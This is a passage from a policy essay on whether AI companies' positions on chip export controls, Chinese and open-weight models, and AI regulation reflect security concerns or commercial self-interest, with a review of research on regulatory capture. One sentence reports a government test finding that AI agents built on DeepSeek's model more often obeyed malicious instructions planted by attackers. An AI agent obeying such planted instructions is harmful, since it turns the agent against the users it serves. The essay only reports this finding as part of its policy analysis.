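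In January 2026 he called the decision on Nvidia's chips "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson later asked Clark why the United States should let private companies build AI for profit when it doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI resembles a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. His answer is fair but incomplete. If the nuclear analogy justifies cutting off China, it also justifies much stricter control over Anthropic than a disclosure law, and the company didn't ask for such control until its 2026 proposals.

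Nvidia has opposed the controls throughout. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they made American suppliers lose the Chinese market and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. When Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In September 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, would restrict competition worldwide. Huang's argument may be right, since controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. He also had a financial interest in making it, because the controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. The company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 over chips it could no longer sell to China.

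Reuters reported that in January 2026 Sacks endorsed a post on X claiming that former Biden and Obama staff were orchestrating the AI OVERWATCH Act and that Amodei had hired some of them to push it.

### Security and profit pointing the same way

The security case for the controls doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. AI can help with cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons design. Chips are the part of the supply chain that the United States and its allies control best, and are much easier to count at a border than software. Republican senators such as Tom Cotton, who has no stake in Anthropic, support the controls for these reasons.

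Chip export controls also reduce the competition Anthropic faces, because Chinese developers with fewer chips train weaker models and can serve fewer customers. The burden falls on Nvidia and Chinese companies and constrains Anthropic very little, so the controls are entrenching by definition. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may also become available to American buyers. That would explain why Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act publicly and Amazon's cloud business reportedly did so in private. Congress left the act out of the 2025 defence bill.

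Either motive is a reason to support the policy, so support for it is weak evidence of either. Cases where the motives conflict are more useful, and Anthropic has faced at least three.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei said no other frontier developer had such a restriction. Outsiders can't check the figure, but any loss is evidence that Anthropic wasn't only trying to weaken Chinese rivals, since that aim gave it no reason to turn away paying customers. It may still have had a commercial motive if it worried that those customers would copy its models.

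Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also planned to buy a great deal of computing power based on Nvidia's chips. Amodei made his comparison with North Korea two months after that. Companies rarely attack the business of an investor and major supplier in public, and profit alone doesn't easily explain it.

In the remaining case, a principle threatened Anthropic's own ability to raise capital, and the company narrowed it. Amodei has often warned that authoritarian governments must not gain control of powerful AI. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He explained that it was hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He still opposed building large data centres in the region.

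OpenAI has different interests in chip exports and made different requests. It supported keeping chips from China, but in its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration it asked for easier exports to countries that committed to democratic AI. Two months later it announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Looser rules would have helped OpenAI's expansion as well as American influence.

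### Requests aimed at Chinese and open-weight models

In the same submission, OpenAI made its most direct request against a competitor. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the United States has shut out of its networks. It proposed that countries wanting the easiest access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment and Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, such as the theft of intellectual property.

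Press reports took this as a call to ban DeepSeek. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it wasn't advocating restrictions on people using such models, and that the condition applied to data centres in countries seeking American chips. The text supports this narrower reading fairly well, but the condition would still have shut Chinese models out of a large share of the world's computing capacity.

The strength of the security argument against a Chinese model depends on how people use it. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China, where the government can demand the data. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own computers sends nothing to China, so the privacy argument doesn't apply, but other risks remain. In September 2025 the federal testing body CAISI reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to obey malicious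 instructions planted by attackers than agents built on leading American models. CAISI also has a mandate to promote American AI, but it published its methods.

These findings could justify keeping the app off government devices, as several states have done, and warning companies about agents. They don't show that a hospital running the weights on its own servers endangers national security, and some less secure American models would raise similar concerns. A rule based on test results would apply to any model that failed, whereas OpenAI's proposal was based partly on the country of origin.

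The companies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training on the outputs of the companies' models. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek. Later that month Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and cited this as a further reason for chip controls. Nobody outside the companies has verified these numbers. If the accusation is accurate, the harm is mostly commercial, but Anthropic also argued that copied models may lose the safeguards of the original.

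The commercial stakes of the main American companies look roughly like this:

| Company | If chip exports to China tighten | If Chinese models face bans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weaker rivals | Fewer cheap substitutes for its paid service and for the open-weight models it has released since August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Weaker rivals | Fewer cheap substitutes, and no open-weight models of its own to promote |
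| Google | Weaker rivals | Less competition for Gemini and for its open-weight Gemma models |
| Meta | Weaker rivals | Less competition for its open-weight models |
| Microsoft | More chips for its cloud | Loses Chinese models that it hosts for customers |
| Nvidia | Loses sales | Little gain, since anyone who runs a Chinese model may need its chips |

The table omits American start-ups, which might lose most from bans on Chinese models. Many build on Chinese open-weight models because these cost little and anyone can modify them. If Sacks was concerned about the start-up ecosystem, a ban on those models would damage it far more than SB 53, which imposes no requirements on a company that only adapts a model.

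General restrictions on open weights would affect Meta and academic researchers as well as Chinese companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly asked for a ban on open weights, and OpenAI warned in September 2026 against turning safety law into one. Some safety rules could act as a ban unintentionally. A duty to shut down models would do so if it covered copies that the developer no longer controls.

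### What research on corporate influence can show

There is little academic work on the subject, and little of it studies the companies' requests directly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulators. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape what officials regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the funding or co-opting of academics, and nine the control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Sacks accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite, bringing about too much regulation.

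The method is suited to identifying which channels exist. It can't measure how often companies use them or whether they work, because the evidence is the opinions of 17 experts. Those experts would have had no better access than anyone else to a company's private reasons.

Research on ordinary rulemaking has firmer data. US agencies must normally accept public comments on proposed rules, so researchers can compare what commenters asked for with the final text. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Among commenters, only businesses influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators, applies this kind of analysis to AI.

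The approach has a gap for frontier AI because legislatures wrote most of the rules in question, and companies lobbied them through letters, meetings and drafts, many of which remain private. Comments also show what a company wanted, and comparing them with the resulting rule can show whether it got it, but the wording may not reveal whether the request was sincere.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' safety and privacy tools can themselves be a means of legal influence. For instance, a technique presented as protecting privacy may also move data handling outside the scope of existing law. The argument concerns the tools' effects, whether or not developers intended them.

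None of these studies can show whether a company's support for a rule is sincere or self-interested, and studying more companies in the same way wouldn't help. *Law Proofing the Future* says there is reason to expect capture in AI because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated in a few firms and officials know less than the industry. Those conditions would give a sincere company influence too. A company's motive may matter less to a legislator than to a critic, because a rule that protects the public does so whatever the company hoped to gain, provided that someone has checked the rule's effect on competitors.

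A more informative study would look for positions that cost a company money, or follow one position over time as the company's interest in it changed. For example, Anthropic's revenue passed $500 million shortly before it endorsed a law with that threshold, and its dependence on Nvidia grew while it lobbied against Nvidia's exports. A few such cases aren't enough for statistics, and the companies choose which of their sacrifices to publicise. The best evidence of motive would be internal documents showing that executives considered a bill's effect on rivals before deciding whether to support it, but outsiders usually see those only after a leak or a lawsuit.
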